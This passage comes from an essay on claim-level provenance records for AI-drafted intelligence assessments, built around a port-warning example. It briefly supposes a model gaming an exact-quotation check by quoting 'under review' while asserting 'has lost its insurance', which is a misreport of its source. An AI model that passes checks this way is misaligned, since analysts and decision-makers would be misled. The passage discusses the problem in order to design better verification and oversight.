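*TRACER* (2026) is stricter and requires at least one quotation behind every sentence, matching the source character by character. The model must also label how the sentence relates to the quotation, for instance as a direct quotation, a compression or an inference. In the port warning, a model could pass the exact-match check by quoting "under review", but still write "has lost its insurance" and label the sentence a compression. The label would still be useful, because a checker could start with compressions and inferences, where qualifiers tend to disappear.

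Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, measured how often an exactly quoted passage is also the right one. They made two small open models follow every claim with a document's identifier and a passage copied from it. In one version of the method, software tracked which part the model was writing and, during a passage, allowed only words that matched the document. It discarded any answer that broke the format. Depending on the model and question set, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 39 to 75 for citing the right document but only from 17 to 55 for citing the right passage.

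These scores may be too harsh. Each passage was scored by how much it overlapped with a reference passage, so a model could lose marks for choosing a different one that supported the claim equally well. GPT-5.4-mini picked the reference passages for two of the three question sets, though the researchers reviewed them. Larger models would probably do better too. Even so, a model can copy the wrong passage from the right document, and forcing it to copy exactly does not solve this. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) therefore treats exact copying and faithfulness to a source's meaning as separate goals.

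The models in that experiment also cited earlier documents more often. On a set of medical questions, 81.8% of their citations went to the first two of five documents. If a model drafting the port warning did the same, the order of the files would affect which evidence the analyst saw, and document F would come last.

Citing by construction prevents invented quotations and lets a reader go straight to the cited passage, but it doesn't establish that the passage supports the claim or that the claim came from it.

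### A minimal record

Software engineers have designed similar records. *Conflicted Records* (2026), on AI-written catalogue entries, calls for claims with a stated type and a permanent identifier, a consistency check that needs no model, and a stored history. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), on checking what AI agents did, puts one claim in each record, with one or more exact locations in the source and the result of the check.

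Adapted to intelligence, the record needs these entries:

1. The claim, in its exact words, with an identifier that never changes.
2. Its type: reported fact, assumption or judgment.
3. The exact passage behind it, and where to find it.
4. A stored copy of the source.
5. The date of the source and, if different, of the observation it reports.
6. The origin of the source's information.
7. The model and the prompt.
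8. Who checked what, when, and with what result.

The table shows this record for the last two sentences of the port warning. In this example, document D is a data company's copy of a trade newsletter, and the analyst had time to open only D, A and F.

| Entry | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | PORT-3: "The operator has lost its insurance" | PORT-4: "We assess that the port will probably not reopen before winter" |
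| Type | Reported fact | Judgment |
| Passage | D, paragraph 2: "Insurers have placed the operator's cover under review" | None states the forecast. It cites A and B, may depend on PORT-3, and assumes that dredging cannot restart before the autumn and that large ships need it |
| Stored copy | D, saved 6 May 2026 | A, B and F, saved 6 May 2026 |
| Dates | Published 2 May; start of the review unknown | A: published 4 May, about 3 May. B: published 5 May, observation date not checked |
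| Origin | Trade newsletter, resold by a data company; the newsletter names no source | A: harbour master's own log. B: not established |
| Model and prompt | PortChat 4.1, 6 May; prompt saved with the draft | The same |
| Check | Analyst, 6 May, 14:10. Compared with D. Not supported: "under review", not "lost". Claim rejected | Analyst, 6 May, 14:25. Read A and searched E and F for "dredg". F reports dredgers due back in June. B not opened. Forecast withdrawn |

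Neither sentence stays in the draft, but the records for both should be kept. If the insurance claim reappears in next week's draft, a colleague who searches the records will see that someone already rejected it and why. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* likewise keeps every claim an agent proposes, with its verification status.

The two assumptions behind the forecast should have their own records. An assumption has no supporting passage, so its record should include what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. A later analyst who learns that dredging can restart in July could then look up every forecast based on the assumption that it couldn't.

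The record has no entry for a removal test, although *ProvenAI* argues for keeping evidence of what influenced an answer separate from the question of whether the answer is correct. An agency could add an entry for the few claims that need the test.

### What can a machine fill in?

Software can fill in the exact wording, the identifier, the stored copy, the model's version, the prompt and the times with little risk of error, because it only copies data it already has. It can also check that the quoted passage appears in the source, and add a hash so that anyone can later confirm that the stored copy has not changed. ICS 206-01 already calls for analysts to provide details of the tool, which they should not have to type by hand.

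A model can propose the type of claim and the passage, but a person should confirm both for any claim that matters, since a fact labelled as a judgment would skip the support check. Similarly, *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews of scientific literature, lets AI suggest values and supporting snippets but requires a person to compare each number with its source before it enters the results, and to verify the categories on which the results depend. *ARISMA* also calls for a record of which entries AI filled in and which a person confirmed, so that suggestions aren't mistaken for confirmed values.

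The origin of the information and the date of the observation take the most human work to establish. Software can flag two documents that share an odd phrase, but finding out who spoke to whom may take a phone call. Often nobody will find out, so "not established" has to be an acceptable entry. Otherwise, analysts would type in the name of the website where they found the claim.

A person or a machine can check the claim, as long as the record shows which did. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a second model call receives only the claim and the cited source, without the conversation that led the first model to the claim. This is a good design because a checker that has read the argument for a claim may accept the evidence for it more readily. The entry should still read "checked by model" rather than "verified".

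### Costs and risks

Most of an analyst's work is checking the claims, and recording the results adds little to it. If writing down a result takes 30 seconds, an analyst who checks 10 of 40 claims spends another five minutes. The software automatically marks the other 30 "not checked". Requiring a person to complete all 40 records would be a mistake, because an analyst with a deadline would fill them in without checking the claims.

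A record that combines a passage with its date and origin could identify an informant, and the AI prompts would show an adversary what the agency wants to know. The full record should therefore stay inside the agency, and only a short version should leave with the claim. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, a 2017 directive, already calls for versions at lower classification levels. It requires the facts, judgments and confidence levels in those versions to be consistent with the original, so an editor who removes the source of the insurance report may not also change a review into a loss.

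An agency can share an identifier with an ally even when it cannot share the source's name. If every copy sent to an ally carries the identifier PORT-3, the agency will recognise its own report when it comes back. Each claim should have a different identifier. If all of an informant's reports shared one, an ally could collect them and work out who had access to all that information.

Readers may trust an elaborate record more than they should. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports a review of a real record from a working system. The record passed the authenticity test but failed the content integrity test, and nobody had measured whether the sources supported the claims. A record from a live demonstration of the same system had nine blank fields with no reason given.

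The project deserves credit for publishing this, because an agency could easily report only the first result, and "authenticity: pass" sounds reassuring. But a signed, complete and unaltered record of sentence 3 would also pass, even though the operator had not lost its insurance.

Analysts should give a reason for every blank, such as "not checked" or "source withheld", so that readers don't mistake a gap for a clean result. A second analyst should also repeat a few randomly chosen checks, starting from the stored copy. This will eventually expose anyone who enters "compared with source" without opening the source, and analysts who know this have a reason to be honest.

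Forty claims with eight entries each make 320 entries for a single assessment, which is too much to read even before counting the searches and drafts in the software's log. In a 2017 directive, ODNI told agencies to let readers find and retrieve sources "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". That is right for readers, but an investigator may need the rest a year later. The agency can keep the full record and show each person only the part they need.

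### What do decision-makers read?

The most direct evidence on this comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced an invented threat to an election and received intelligence that supposedly came from an AI system.

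The officials scrutinised this intelligence much more closely than they would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a system they couldn't interpret, and they wanted other evidence to corroborate its output. They trusted AI more to spot that something had happened than to explain why, so they might have accepted a machine's report that two ships had left the port, but not its forecast of a closure lasting until winter.

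Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the system. Those who understood the subject led the discussion and left the others out of parts of it. One official who admitted knowing little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Extra information can therefore discourage some of the people it is meant to help from speaking.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers, with an assessment that anyone can understand and technical material available on request. That fits a claim-level record well, but their proposal for combining the technical measures fits less well. Analysts would first reduce the measures to a model's accuracy and past consistency, then to a single rating of statistical confidence, which would help determine the wording of the assessment. A single rating makes sense for a system that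 does one task, like the notional classifier in the exercise, but readers can't use it to identify which sentence of a drafted warning to doubt.

The study ended in January 2024, and the researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar, so officials may now be too trusting instead. The exercise was also small, and the participants may have been more careful than usual because they knew that researchers were watching. Later work from the same centre looks at the supply of assurance rather than its readers. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

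None of this shows whether commanders would act differently if they saw the result of a check beside a sentence. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups of officers the original port warning and adding the line "Source reports a review, not a loss" under the insurance claim for one group. They could then compare how many officers in each group reroute the convoy.
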